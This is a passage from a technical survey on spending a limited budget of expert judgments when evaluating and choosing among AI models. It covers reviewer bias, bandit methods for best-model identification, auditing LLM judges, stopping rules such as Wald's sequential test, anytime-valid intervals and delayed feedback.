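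Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, worked out how badly the independence assumption can fail. In their model, reviewers either pass or fail a label that the team already holds, and a bias may push all of them in the same direction. Suppose reviewers normally pass 80% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones, but a shared preference for long answers would make them pass 80% of wrong labels that favor a long answer. The team starts out 70% sure that its label is correct and 30% sure that the bias is active. If eight of ten reviewers pass the label, a team that assumes independence will be 99.99% sure that it is correct, while a team that allows for the bias will be about 85% sure. If reviews keep arriving in the same proportion, the second team's belief will settle at about 84%. Yang and colleagues proved that a team that assumes independence becomes certain of a wrong label whenever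 the bias is strong enough to make most reviewers pass it.

The remedy is to use a source that the bias doesn't affect in the same way. Suppose someone who is not biased toward long answers labels the item from scratch, also with 80% accuracy, and disagrees with the current label. The second team's belief in that label drops from 85% to 58%, and another such disagreement lowers it to about 26%. The team that assumed independence would need seven such disagreements to change its mind.

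In simulations with a high penalty for wrong labels, the method that tracked the bias accepted wrong labels in 4 to 10% of cases, compared with 11 to 17% for the method that assumed independence. When the penalty was lower, the bias-tracking method often accepted more wrong labels than the other, because further checks would have cost more than they saved. The simulations gave it a list of possible biases and how strongly each one affected each source. Such a list would leave out any bias that nobody suspected. Yang and colleagues also tested the method on a set of factual claims, where it made no labeling errors, but all the reviewers were language models.

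### Items with known answers

Teams usually guard against inaccurate annotators by mixing in items whose answers they already know. To tell an annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 from one with 0.6, a team can include 20 such items and trust anyone who gets at least 16 right. This rule misjudges each kind of annotator about 5% of the time. Testing six experts this way takes 120 labels, which is 60% of a 200-label budget but only about 2% of all labels if each expert goes on to label 1,000 items.

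Karger and colleagues note that an entrance exam doesn't guarantee that workers will keep trying after they pass. Spreading the seeded items through the whole job addresses this and can also reveal fatigue.

Seeded items reveal a shared blind spot only if some of them are items the experts get wrong. If all the experts are wrong about the same 5% of items, 20 random seeds will include none of those items 36% of the time. The answer key must also come from a different source, such as a biopsy result or a laboratory measurement, because a key written by the same kind of expert will contain the same mistakes.

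A team can also check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, which Wang and colleagues' method never sends to an expert. If 10% of those verdicts are wrong, 29 checks will find at least one error with 95% probability. But if each check costs as much as ten ordinary labels, 29 checks cost as much as 290 labels, which exceeds the whole budget of 200. Recruiting experts with different training is cheaper because their labels cost the same as any others. If only some of them have a blind spot, it will show up as disagreement.

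## How should a fixed number of expert judgments be divided among competing models?

Suppose a team has eight candidate models, or eight checkpoints saved while training one model, and can pay for 240 expert judgments. Each model is again an arm, and each yes-or-no judgment of one of its answers is a pull. The team uses all 240 judgments and then picks one model. Only the quality of that pick matters, as in simple regret. Bandit theorists call this problem fixed-budget best-arm identification and usually score a method by its probability of picking the wrong model. In the fixed-confidence version, the team instead chooses an acceptable error probability, say 5%, and tries to reach it with as few judgments as possible.

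An equal split gives each model 30 judgments. A model that fails most of its first ten answers then gets as many as each of the two strongest models, which are the hardest to tell apart.

### Two ways to drop weak models

Sequential halving, which Zohar Karnin, Tomer Koren and Oren Somekh introduced in 2013, works like Li and Cheung's algorithm when all judgments cost the same. It spends equally on each round and drops the worse half of the models after each one. With eight models and 240 judgments, it runs three rounds of 80. Each model gets 10 judgments in the first round, and the four with the lowest scores drop out. The remaining four get 20 more each, and the last two get another 40 each, so each finalist ends up with 70 judgments.

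Successive rejects, which Jean-Yves Audibert, Sébastien Bubeck and Rémi Munos published in 2010, drops one model at a time. A model dropped when $j$ models remain has received a number of judgments proportional to $1/j$. With this budget, that number is about $105/j$, rounded up.

| Final place | Even split | Successive rejects | Sequential halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 30 each | 53 each | 70 each |
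| 3rd | 30 | 35 | 30 |
| 4th | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| 5th | 30 | 21 | 10 |
| 6th | 30 | 18 | 10 |
| 7th | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| 8th | 30 | 14 | 10 |

Suppose the two strongest models have yes rates of 0.8 and 0.7. With 30 judgments each, the weaker one scores higher about 18% of the time, and with 70 each, about 8%. Sequential halving gains this extra precision at the risk of dropping the best model early. A model with a yes rate of 0.8 gets six or fewer yes verdicts out of ten about 12% of the time. It usually survives such a start, because it is dropped only if four rivals beat it, but the risk grows when many rivals are nearly as good.

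### How the gaps set the difficulty

The guarantee for successive rejects depends on the gaps between the models. Let $\Delta_j$ be the difference in yes rate between the best model and the $j$th best. When $j$ models remain, at least one of them is $\Delta_j$ or more behind the best. The method can drop the best model at that point only if this weaker model scores at least as well, and after $m$ judgments on each, the probability of that is at most $e^{-m\Delta_j^2}$. Since $m$ is proportional to $1/j$, the danger depends on $j/\Delta_j^2$. The largest such value is Li and Cheung's measure of difficulty for judgments that all cost the same:

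$$H_2 = \max_{j \ge 2} \frac{j}{\Delta_j^2}.$$

Adding up the risks over all phases gives, for $K$ models and $T$ judgments,

$$P(\text{wrong model}) \le \frac{K(K-1)}{2}\exp\left(-\frac{T-K}{c_K H_2}\right), \qquad c_K = \frac12 + \sum_{i=2}^{K}\frac1i.$$

For eight models, $c_K$ is about 2.2. Sequential halving has a guarantee of the same form with different constants.

Two fields of eight models each have a best model at 0.8. In the first field, one rival is at 0.7 and the other six are at 0.5. The rival gives $2/0.1^2 = 200$ and the last model gives $8/0.3^2 = 89$, so $H_2 = 200$. In the second field, all seven rivals are at 0.7, so $H_2 = 8/0.1^2 = 800$. The bound falls to 5% at about 2,800 judgments for the first field and about 11,200 for the second.

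At 240 judgments the bound is above 1 for both fields, so it guarantees nothing. The methods do much better in practice. Even an equal split picks the best model about 80% of the time in the first field and a little under half the time in the second. The formula is still useful for comparing how difficult problems are. Adding six strong candidates quadruples the difficulty, while adding six weak ones increases it only a little.

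### Why no method is best for every set of models

Aurélien Garivier and Emilie Kaufmann solved the fixed-confidence problem in 2016. They worked out the minimum number of judgments any method needs on a given set of models as the accepted error shrinks, and gave a single method, Track-and-Stop, that achieves this minimum on every set. Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, proved that no such solution exists for the fixed-budget problem when there are three or more models.

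The proof compares real methods with an imaginary planner who knows every model's yes rate but uses it only to fix each model's share of the judgments in advance. A method that was best everywhere would have to match this planner on every set of models. Goldberger shows that for any method there is some set on which its error falls more slowly than the planner's, by a factor of at least $1 + \ln(K)/8$. For normally distributed scores the proof gives a larger factor, 1.17 for three models and 1.67 for eight, so with eight models every method has a bad case in which it needs about 67% more judgments than the planner to reach the same small error.

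The difficulty comes from unlucky starts. Suppose the early verdicts put model 1 slightly ahead of model 2, with the others far behind. Model 1 may be the best, but so may model 2, model 3 or any of the others. Discovering that model 2 is the best takes judgments on models 1 and 2, while discovering that model 3 is the best takes judgments on model 3. The planner knows which case it is in, but a real method has to guard against all of them. Under fixed confidence, an unlucky start matters less because the team can keep collecting judgments until they find the mistake. Under a fixed budget they can't, so the errors come from these rare unlucky starts.

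The fixed-budget and fixed-confidence problems are still closely related. Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*, give a procedure that turns any good fixed-confidence method into a fixed-budget one. It divides the budget into stages and runs the fixed-confidence method in each, starting with a very strict error level and relaxing it from stage to stage. The answer comes from the first stage in which the method finishes within its share of the budget. With 240 judgments and eight models, one natural choice is four stages of 60 judgments, with error levels of 0.4%, 6%, 25% and 50%. The procedure needs more judgments than the original method only by logarithmic factors.

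Balagopalan and colleagues note that this doesn't produce a method that is best for every set of models, so their result is consistent with Goldberger's. In their experiments, the procedure could beat existing fixed-budget methods. But with 240 judgments, a stage gives each model only seven or eight judgments, so the strict early stages will almost never finish unless one model is far ahead. A team with a small budget has more to gain from better comparisons than from looking for the ideal way to divide its judgments.

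### Judging models on the same items

An easy improvement is to have the experts judge every model on the same questions. Suppose both models are right on 68% of questions and both are wrong on 18%. Only the stronger model is right on 12%, and only the weaker model is right on 2%, so their yes rates are 0.8 and 0.7 as before. If each model answers its own random questions, the difference in score has a variance of 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37 per pair of judgments. If they answer the same questions, the variance falls to 0.13 because question difficulty affects both models alike. With 70 judgments each, the chance that the weaker model comes out ahead drops from about 8% to about 1%.

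This works because the models tend to fail on the same questions. If they never did, the variance would be 0.49 and shared questions would make the comparison worse. That could happen when one model is strong in chemistry and the other in law.

Shared questions also violate the standard assumption that arms are independent. Elimination methods can still be run unchanged, since they only compare scores, but the bound above does not account for the gain from sharing questions.

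Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, tested the idea on more than 2,000 publicly available models from four families, with 2,500 benchmark questions that software could grade. They changed sequential halving so that all surviving models answered the same questions in each round, and the first round cut the field to 100 models instead of in half. They ran each method 100 times per family. For each method, the table gives the average rank of the model it picked (1 is the best), as a range over the four families.

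| Method | 10 questions per model on average | 50 questions per model on average |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 30 to 222 | 17 to 115 |
| Successive rejects | 26 to 172 | 17 to 92 |
| Sequential halving | 15 to 75 | 8 to 41 |
| Halving with both changes | 3 to 16 | 2 to 4 |

With 50 questions per model, shared questions alone improved the average rank in one family from 41 to 11. They added less once the early cut was in place, and had no consistent effect with 10 questions per model, because scores from so few questions are noisy. The early cut worked because the vast majority of the models were more than 10 points worse than the best one. A team choosing among eight strong candidates has no such group of weak models to remove. The budgets were also far beyond what experts could supply. Testing the 650 models in the largest of these families on 50 questions each takes 32,500 verdicts.

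### Evidence from human judges

In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) replayed 290,000 human scores of machine translations from 37 campaigns, which averaged 15 models and 570 items each. Every method first scored all the models on five items and then chose which model to score next. The researchers measured how well each method's ranking agreed with the ranking from the full data, counting mistakes near the top more heavily. Perfect agreement scores 1.

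Averaged over budgets, an even split scored 0.924 and successive rejects 0.949. A very simple rule, which picks the next model at random with probability proportional to 1 divided by its current rank, did as well as any, with 0.951. A greedy method that could see the true ranking also scored 0.951. Going from 0.924 to 0.951 removes about a third of the weighted errors in the order of pairs.

With eight models, 240 judgments and a stable ranking, the rule would give the leader 88 judgments, the runner-up 44 and the last model 11. Zouhar and colleagues proved that this rule is the best for their top-heavy measure when all models' scores are equally noisy. A team that only wants the winner does slightly better with sequential halving, because it gives the top two models 70 judgments each and so compares them more precisely.

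Dropping models early makes the order of the items important. If all models start with the easiest items, the models that stay longer go on to harder ones and their averages fall unfairly. This order lowered the score of successive rejects to 0.749. Zouhar and colleagues recovered most of the loss by treating each score as the sum of the model's quality, the item's difficulty and noise. They estimated quality and difficulty and filled in the missing scores before comparing models, which raised the result to 0.912. With this correction, starting with items that were hard for their cost even helped, and the rank-based rule reached 0.962.

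The replays couldn't test how annotators react to the method. Late in the process, annotators see mostly good translations and may start to mark more strictly, which would lower the scores of models judged mostly at that stage. Organizers of a large annual machine translation competition still adopted this kind of sampling for live human evaluation in 2026.

### When one label scores every model

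When the expert writes out the correct answer to each question, that one label scores every model, so dropping a weak model saves no expert time. In that case, the team has to decide which questions to label.

Durmazkeser and colleagues' method needs all the questions in advance. Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Which LLM to pick?*, consider questions that arrive one at a time, so the team must decide immediately whether to get an expert label for each. Their method keeps a probability that each model is the best. For a new question, it assumes each model's answer in turn is correct and measures the resulting spread in the models' losses. It multiplies the largest spread by a measure of the remaining uncertainty about which model is best, and requests a label with that probability.

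For example, suppose two models are equally likely to be the best and their answers to a question have a similarity of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method buys the label with probability 0.16. If one model instead has a 90% probability of being the best, the probability of buying the label falls to about 0.03, although a minimum rate keeps it above zero for every question. To correct for this uneven selection, the method divides each observed loss by the probability of buying its label.

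In tests on ten datasets and more than 130 models, the method needed up to 72% fewer labels than the best competing method to find the best model reliably. When any model within 2.5% of the best was good enough, it saved labels on only five datasets, made no difference on three, and needed 20% and 28% more on the other two. The tests scored answers by their textual similarity to a reference, which can differ from an expert's judgment.

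When answers fall into fixed categories, labeling only the items on which the models disagree captures much of the benefit of more elaborate methods. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four setups of a system that sorts bank customers' queries by topic. All four gave the same topic for 338 of the 385 queries, so only labels on the other 47 could help the team choose. To be 95% confident of choosing a setup within one percentage point of the best, random labeling took 222 labels on average, and labeling only the queries with disagreement took 28. A more elaborate method that also chose among those 47 queries took 24.

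### Checking a biased judge

Experts often don't have time to look at every disagreement, so the team has a language model grade all the answers. These grades are proxy scores, which are cheap and always available but may be biased. The judge may favor some models, for instance because it gives long answers higher grades. Suppose it passes 75% of the answers from each of two models. Experts might accept 80% from the first and 70% from the second, or the other way round, and the judge's scores would be the same in both cases. Ao and colleagues proved that a method that uses only the judge's scores can therefore be wrong at least half the time, however many scores it collects.

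Their remedy is to have experts check some of the answers and estimate the quality of model $k$ by

$$\hat\theta_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{t}\left[F_t + \frac{A_t}{\pi_t}\,(Y_t - F_t)\right],$$

where the sum runs over the model's $N_k$ graded answers. $F_t$ is the judge's score, $Y_t$ is the expert's, $A_t$ is 1 if an expert checked the answer and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_t$ is the probability with which the team sent it to an expert.

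Suppose the judge passes 800 of a model's 1,000 answers. It was unsure about 200 answers, and the team sends half of those to experts, along with one in eight of the other 800. The experts overturn 40 passes among the 100 unsure answers they check and 5 among the 100 others, and agree with the rest. Dividing each count by the probability that such an answer was checked gives an estimated 40/0.5 + 5/0.125 = 120 mistakes in 1,000 answers, so the corrected score is 68%. A plain average over the 200 checks would lower the score by 45/200, or 22.5 points, which is too much because unsure answers make up half of the checks but only a fifth of all answers.

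Ao and colleagues price a judge's score at 1 cent and a human review at 20 cents, so their mixed plan costs $10 for the judge and $40 for the experts. Reaching the same precision with experts alone would take about 377 reviews, or $75. But 20 cents pays for only 12 seconds of an expert who earns $60 an hour. At $50 per review, the mixed plan costs about $10,000 and experts alone would cost almost $19,000. A higher price for experts therefore makes the judge more attractive, but nearly all of the money then goes to expert time.

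It also matters which answers the experts check. The most efficient rule makes the probability of checking an answer proportional to the typical size of the judge's errors, measured by their root mean square. If the mean squared error is five times as large on one type of question as on another, experts should check the first type a little more than twice as often. In simulations that Ao and colleagues reported in a March 2026 version of the paper, this rule cut total costs by 48 to 50% compared with checking all answers at the same rate.

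The results on real data were mixed. In the March version, the method picked the best of three setups for sorting support tickets in all 40 trials, with experts checking about 10% of the cases. But the three sorted tickets about equally well, and their scores differed mainly because of a penalty for long responses, which the team could have measured without experts. On a benchmark of conversations with six models, the method found the best one in only 32% of trials, compared with 17% for a random guess. In the November version, the method's intervals for four setups were correct in all 1,000 simulated runs, but no run gathered enough evidence to stop within 2,000 rounds.

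Those tests aimed at a fixed confidence, whereas *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) uses the same kind of correction with a fixed budget. It starts from a partly filled table of scores, with one row per model and one column per question. The method represents each model and each question by a short list of numbers, fits these to the scores already in the table, and uses them to predict the missing ones. It then corrects the predictions with the real results and always chooses the model with the highest optimistic estimate to test next.

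In tests on sets of 1,000 models, this method found the best model 95% of the time with up to 46% fewer model runs than the same bandit method needed without predictions. Using the predictions without correcting them gave the worst results, worse than ignoring them. The savings were in computing, because responses were graded against answer keys. The method also learned its description of each question from the scores of about 2,200 older models, which a team with newly written, expert-graded questions would not have.

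## When should labeling stop?

Most methods for choosing among models use a budget fixed in advance. A team that is free to stop early must also decide, after each verdict, whether to buy another.

After any history of labels $H$, the team can stop and act on what it knows, or pay $c$ for one more label and face the same choice again. Let $S(H)$ be the expected value of the best decision the team could make now. The value of the whole problem is then

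$$V(H) = \max\Big\{ S(H),\; \max_x \big( -c + E_y[V(H,x,y)] \big) \Big\},$$

where $x$ is a label the team could buy and $y$ is the verdict that comes back. The team should stop as soon as $S(H)$ is at least as large as the other term. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) derives the same rule for a program that has to decide how long to compute before acting. The hard part is the value of continuing, which calls for the same dynamic programming as the exact labeling plan.

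An upper limit on the number of labels is easier to find than the best stopping point. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved in *Selecting Computations* that the optimal policy buys, on average, no more labels than the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) divided by the price per label. In the earlier release example, EVPI was $70,000, so if reviews cost $500 each, the developer should expect to buy at most 140.

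### Wald's sequential test

The stopping problem has a simple solution when only two truths are possible. Suppose the developer in the release example can hire any number of independent reviewers for $500 each, and each reviewer is right 55% of the time. Every pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and every rejection divides them by the same number. The developer's belief therefore depends only on the number of passes minus the number of rejections.

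Under the best policy, the developer releases the model once passes outnumber rejections by 7 and holds it back once rejections outnumber passes by 6. This takes about 38 reviews on average and is worth about $17,400 after paying the reviewers. The best plan with a fixed number of reviews buys about 30 and is worth about $9,000. It is worth less because it buys the same number whether the early reviews agree or conflict.

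This policy is an instance of the sequential probability ratio test, which Wald designed in April 1943 according to *Testing randomness* (2019). The tester computes the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observations so far under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. The tester continues while the ratio stays between two constants, $B < A$, and decides between the hypotheses as soon as it leaves that interval. In the example, $A$ is about 4.1 and $B$ about 0.30, and the developer releases 19% of unsafe models and holds back 24% of safe ones.

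Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates at least as low as those of Wald's test needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. A test with a fixed number of reviews would need about 62 to achieve the error rates in the example. The proof assigns a loss to each kind of error and to each observation. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) explains that, for suitable losses, Wald's test has the lowest expected total loss, which would be impossible if another test had the same error rates and needed fewer observations on average.

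The theorem requires each hypothesis to be a single known value, such as "reviewers pass this model 55% of the time". *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (2017), which is about when to stop a trial, notes this limit and adds that the smallest sample may not be the right goal. A failure rate can take any value, and a model just short of the required standard is a smaller problem for a developer than a dangerous one.

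### When the next label is not worth its price

Stopping when the next label is worth less than it costs can end labeling too early. In this example, a developer following that rule would buy no reviews, because a single 55% review is worth nothing (the value of information is non-concave), and would give up the $17,400.

Hay and colleagues proved that the myopic rule, which buys another label only when that label is worth its price by itself, can be wrong only by stopping too early. Whenever the rule continues, the optimal policy does too, so a team can trust the rule in those cases.

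The recommendation to stop is reliable only if the rule would also stop in every situation that further labels could lead to. Hay and colleagues used this fact to limit the number of labels needed to compare an untested prompt, with a flat prior on its yes rate, against one with a known yes rate of $\lambda$. If a label costs $c$, in units where a yes rate of 1 is worth 1, the optimal policy uses at most $\lambda(1-\lambda)/c - 3$ labels. For $\lambda = 0.8$ and $c = 0.001$, where a label costs as much as a tenth of a percentage point of yes rate is worth, the limit is 157 labels.

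### A fixed price for every label

In a live service, the gain from a label depends on how many answers the service has yet to give. In *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) worked out when to stop if every label costs the same amount $c$. Schur and colleagues later studied the problem with label prices that differ between options.

Their starting point is an ordinary bandit algorithm whose total loss over the first $n$ labeled rounds is at most $K\sqrt{n}$, where $K$ is a constant that depends on the algorithm and the number of options. The average loss per round is then at most $K/\sqrt{n}$. They assume that this average gets no worse after labeling stops. Over $T$ rounds, the price of the labels and the loss from imperfect choices together come to at most

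$$cn + \frac{TK}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Each extra label adds $c$ to the first term and takes about $TK/(2n^{3/2})$ off the second. The total is smallest where these are equal, which gives

$$n = \left(\frac{TK}{2c}\right)^{2/3}.$$

Suppose a service will answer a million questions, an acceptable answer is worth $1, a label costs $10 and $K = 1$. The formula gives $50{,}000^{2/3}$, or about 1,357 labels. They cost about $13,600, and the remaining loss is at most about $27,100, so the total is at most about $40,700. Stopping after 500 labels would raise this bound to $49,700, and continuing to 5,000 would raise it to $64,100. A service with eight times as many questions should buy four times as many labels.

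The number of labels depends heavily on $K$, which comes from a worst-case guarantee. For two options and a 5% chance of failure, the formula that Tucker and colleagues used in their experiments gives a $K$ of about 47, which raises the number of labels to nearly 18,000. The number is also fixed regardless of the verdicts, so a service buys as many labels when one option is obviously better as when the two are nearly equal.

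Their second rule, called worth-it-width, responds to the verdicts. Suppose one option is better than another by $\Delta$ per answer. Establishing which is better takes up to about $8\log(2T/\delta)/\Delta^2$ labels, where $\delta$ is the accepted probability of error. Committing to the wrong option for the whole period costs $T\Delta$. As the gap shrinks, finding it gets more expensive and ignoring it gets cheaper. With $k$ options, the two costs balance at about

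$$w = \left(\frac{8c\log(2kT/\delta)}{T}\right)^{1/3}.$$

In the example with two options and $\delta = 0.05$, $w$ is about 0.11. The rule computes a confidence interval for each option and takes the one with the highest lower limit as the provisional choice. It stops when no rival's upper limit is more than $w$ above that lower limit. Until then, the next label goes to either the provisional choice or the rival with the highest upper limit, whichever has fewer labels.

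Tucker and colleagues also proved that every algorithm must lose at least on the order of $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ in the worst case. In the hard case, one option is better than the rest by about $\varepsilon = (c/T)^{1/3}$. An algorithm needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels to find that option, which cost $c/\varepsilon^2$, and it loses about $T\varepsilon$ without them. Both amounts equal $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, which is about $21,500 in the example, ignoring constants. Buying a fixed number of labels achieves this rate.

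In simulations with two options, Tucker and colleagues compared worth-it-width with a version that kept buying labels until one option was clearly better. The two did about equally well when the gap between the options was large. When the gap was small, the second version did much worse because it kept buying labels to resolve a difference that hardly mattered. A third rule buys a label whenever the label would lower an upper bound on the future loss by more than $c$, and it did at least as well as worth-it-width. This rule can also choose which questions to label. On recorded data about which news articles readers clicked, it did as well as a model trained on all the data without paying for labels, while the rule that buys a fixed number of labels bought too many.

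### What the remaining budget can still change

A team with a fixed budget and a single final choice may not have a price per label to compare against. It can ask instead how much the labels it has left could improve the choice. Let $b$ be the expected quality of the current favorite, $M$ the expected quality of the best candidate if the team knew everything, and $\text{OPT}_B$ the value of the best plan for the remaining $B$ labels. The expected shortfall from stopping now is

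$$M - b = (M - \text{OPT}_B) + (\text{OPT}_B - b).$$

No plan can recover $M - \text{OPT}_B$ with the remaining labels, so only $\text{OPT}_B - b$ counts in favor of continuing. A team that looks at the whole shortfall, $M - b$, may keep labeling when it has almost nothing left to gain.

Guha bounds $\text{OPT}_B$ without finding the best plan, using the relaxed problem described earlier, which puts a penalty $\eta$ on each recommendation and $\lambda$ on each label. For any nonnegative penalties, $\text{OPT}_B$ is at most $\eta + \lambda B$ plus the sum of what each candidate could contribute on its own after subtracting its penalties. If this bound, which Guha calls a certificate, exceeds $b$ by at most $r$, stopping adds at most $r$ to the simple regret of whatever policy the team was following.

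In an example adapted from Guha, a team has one prompt with a known quality of 0.6 and 10,000 unread ones. Each unread prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being perfect and is otherwise useless, and one label reveals which. The team has a budget of 1,000 more labels but can switch prompts only ten times, perhaps because experts need a briefing for each. At least one unread prompt is almost certainly perfect, so knowing every prompt's quality would add about 0.4. Labeling one unread prompt adds 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004 on average, so labeling ten adds at most 0.004. A team willing to lose 0.005 can stop immediately. Without the limit on switches, the 1,000 labels could add about 0.25, and stopping would be a serious mistake.

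The calculation is practical for small problems. With five models and 200 labels left, it involves about 100,000 pairs of counts. A loose bound can only delay stopping, and because the bound holds for every history, the team can check it after every label without adding error. However, the bound relies on the prior being right and on the candidates being independent, which excludes models judged on the same questions.

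### Stopping a training campaign

Stopping is harder to time when the labels train a classifier, because the team doesn't know how accurate the classifier is. Measuring accuracy takes a separate labeled test set, which uses up the labels that active selection was supposed to save. The survey *Active Learning* (2020) therefore concludes that the stopping rule has to rely on statistics from the training process itself.

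Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues (2021), in *Hitting the Target*, compared 13 such rules on nine datasets. They scored each one by its total cost,

$$C = (1-a)\,m\,n + j\,l,$$

where $a$ is the accuracy of the classifier when labeling stops, $m$ the cost of a mistake, $n$ the number of predictions over the classifier's lifetime, $j$ the number of labels bought and $l$ the price of a label. The table describes five of the rules and their results with support vector machines, a standard type of classifier.

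| Condition for stopping | When it stopped |
|---|---|
| Recent classifiers almost always agree on a fixed set of items | Close to where accuracy leveled off |
| No prediction on the unlabeled items changes between two rounds | Close to that point, but later |
| The classifier's own estimate of its error falls below 1% | Late, and in some runs never |
| The variance of its uncertainty falls twice in a row | Early, while accuracy was still rising fast |
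| The most uncertain unlabeled item has almost no entropy left | On only one of the nine datasets |

Rules based on changes in predictions were the most dependable. The rule based on agreement among recent classifiers was the cheapest over a wide range of moderate prices. Its measure of agreement had a correlation of 0.85 with true accuracy, the highest of any rule. Only six of the 13 rules stopped in every run.

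The best rule depends on what mistakes cost. For a classifier that reads 336,000 mammograms in a year, Pullar-Strecker and colleagues estimated that each mistake costs $10,742 and each label costs $13.60. One percentage point of accuracy is then worth $36 million, or 2.7 million labels, so the best rules stopped late. They also considered an advertiser who makes 2,000 predictions, where each mistake costs $20 and each label costs $1. A percentage point is then worth only 400 labels, and the two rules based on changes in predictions did best.

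These results don't transfer perfectly to other classifiers. With small neural networks, the rule based on agreement among recent classifiers never triggered a stop on one of the datasets. The experiments also started from ten labels and used no pretrained models. A team today would usually start from a pretrained model, and its accuracy may level off much sooner. Stable predictions can also be wrong, since a classifier trained on labels from experts with a shared blind spot will converge on the same mistake.

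Most of these rules don't include prices, so a team has to guess which one suits its costs. *Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* (2007) proposes a rule that includes the price of a label and stops where the expected total cost is lowest. In experiments, the rule's stopping times were close to optimal. But it needs some randomly chosen labels to estimate the error, and Pullar-Strecker and colleagues left it out of their comparison partly because those labels improve the classifier less than actively selected ones.

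### Looking at the results while labels arrive

Teams often stop simply because the estimate looks precise enough. Suppose a team estimating what share of a model's answers experts accept collects up to 1,000 labels, computes an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every 100, and stops when the interval supports a decision. Each interval has about a 5% chance of missing the true rate, but the chance that at least one of the ten misses is about 19%, and it keeps growing with more checks. A team that stops at the first interval clearly above its release threshold is more likely to stop on one of these errors.

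An anytime-valid interval solves this because it has a 95% chance of containing the true value at every check simultaneously. One way to construct it uses imaginary bets. To test whether the acceptance rate could be 80%, a gambler starts with $1, which grows by 80% after each rejected answer and shrinks by 20% after each accepted one. If the rate really is 80%, the bet is fair, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 1. A gambler making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so the team can reject 80% as soon as the gambler has $20. If the true rate is 60%, reaching $20 takes about 30 labels. The interval is the set of rates that remain after the team repeats this test for every possible rate, with bets in both directions.

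*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) combines such bets with cheap automated judges. Language models score every item, and people check some of them. The method uses past checks to estimate how uncertain the human label is for each kind of item, and has people check the uncertain kinds more often. It corrects for this uneven checking in the same way as Ao and colleagues. Because the checks are random, the interval stays valid even if all the judges share a bias, although a bad judge makes it wider.

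One test of the method used 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. The test estimated how often a DeepSeek model acting as judge agreed with the human choice, which was about 62% of the time. The method needed about 870 human labels to get an interval 10 percentage points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. In simulations, using the method to choose which items to check required 10% fewer labels than checking at random. Checking the items on which the judges disagreed most did markedly worse than random checking, because disagreement among judges was a poor guide to how uncertain the human label was.

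Being able to stop at any time requires more labels. At this agreement rate, a plain random sample with a size fixed in advance needs only about 360 labels for an ordinary interval of the same width, without automated judges. A team that knows how precise its estimate has to be, and will check the results only once, should therefore fix the sample size. Anytime-valid intervals are more useful when the answer may turn out to be obvious, as with the model that experts accept 60% of the time when the threshold is 80%.

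Gao and colleagues' guarantee assumes that human labels contain no errors and that the mix of items stays the same throughout. If experts become stricter partway through, the interval can narrow around an average that describes neither period.

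## What if expert verdicts arrive late?

Most of the policies so far use each verdict before buying the next label, but in practice verdicts often arrive late. An expert may need a week for each item, items may wait in a queue because the team has sent the experts more than they can read, or nobody may be able to tell whether an answer was good until months later. A team that can pause loses only time, but a live service has to keep answering its users before the verdicts arrive.

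### A fixed wait

Suppose a service chooses among five models, one with a yes rate of 0.8 and four with 0.7, and each verdict arrives 100 answers after the answer it concerns. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, showed that a wait like this adds to cumulative regret instead of multiplying it. Their method keeps a separate store of verdicts for each model and runs an ordinary bandit algorithm on the stores. When the algorithm asks for a verdict on model 3, it takes one from model 3's store. If that store is empty, the service keeps using model 3 until a verdict on it arrives. The algorithm therefore runs as it would without any delay, and the only extra loss comes from answers whose verdicts are still outstanding:

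$$E[R_n] \le E[R_n^{\text{no delay}}] + \sum_i \Delta_i\, E[G_i].$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is how much worse model $i$ is than the best one, and $G_i$ is the largest number of verdicts on model $i$ outstanding at once. In the example, $G_i$ is at most 100, so the service loses at most 4 × 0.1 × 100 = 40 acceptable answers to the delay, whether it gives 10,000 answers or a million.

The proof assumes that each model's verdicts follow fixed probabilities and that the length of the wait is independent of the verdict. Otherwise one stored verdict can't replace another. If an adversary can choose each answer's quality, Joulani and colleagues run many copies of the algorithm, each waiting for its own verdict before acting again. With 100 copies, each handles 1% of the answers. If one copy's regret grows with the square root of the number of answers it handles, the total is $100\sqrt{n/100} = 10\sqrt{n}$,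 ten times the regret without delay.

*Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives the best achievable order of regret in the adversarial case as $\sqrt{TK} + \sqrt{D}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, $K$ the number of arms and $D$ the sum of all the delays. For the five models and 10,000 answers, the two terms are about 224 and 1,000, ignoring constants. For a million answers they are about 2,200 and 10,000, so the regret from the delay keeps growing.

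When the probabilities are fixed, a few very late verdicts do little harm. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, proved a regret bound of order

$$\min_q \Big\{ \frac{R}{q} + d(q) \Big\},$$

where $R$ is the usual bound without delay and $d(q)$ is the time within which a share $q$ of the verdicts arrives. If experts return 60% of verdicts within 50 answers and never return the rest, the bound is about $1.7R + 50$.

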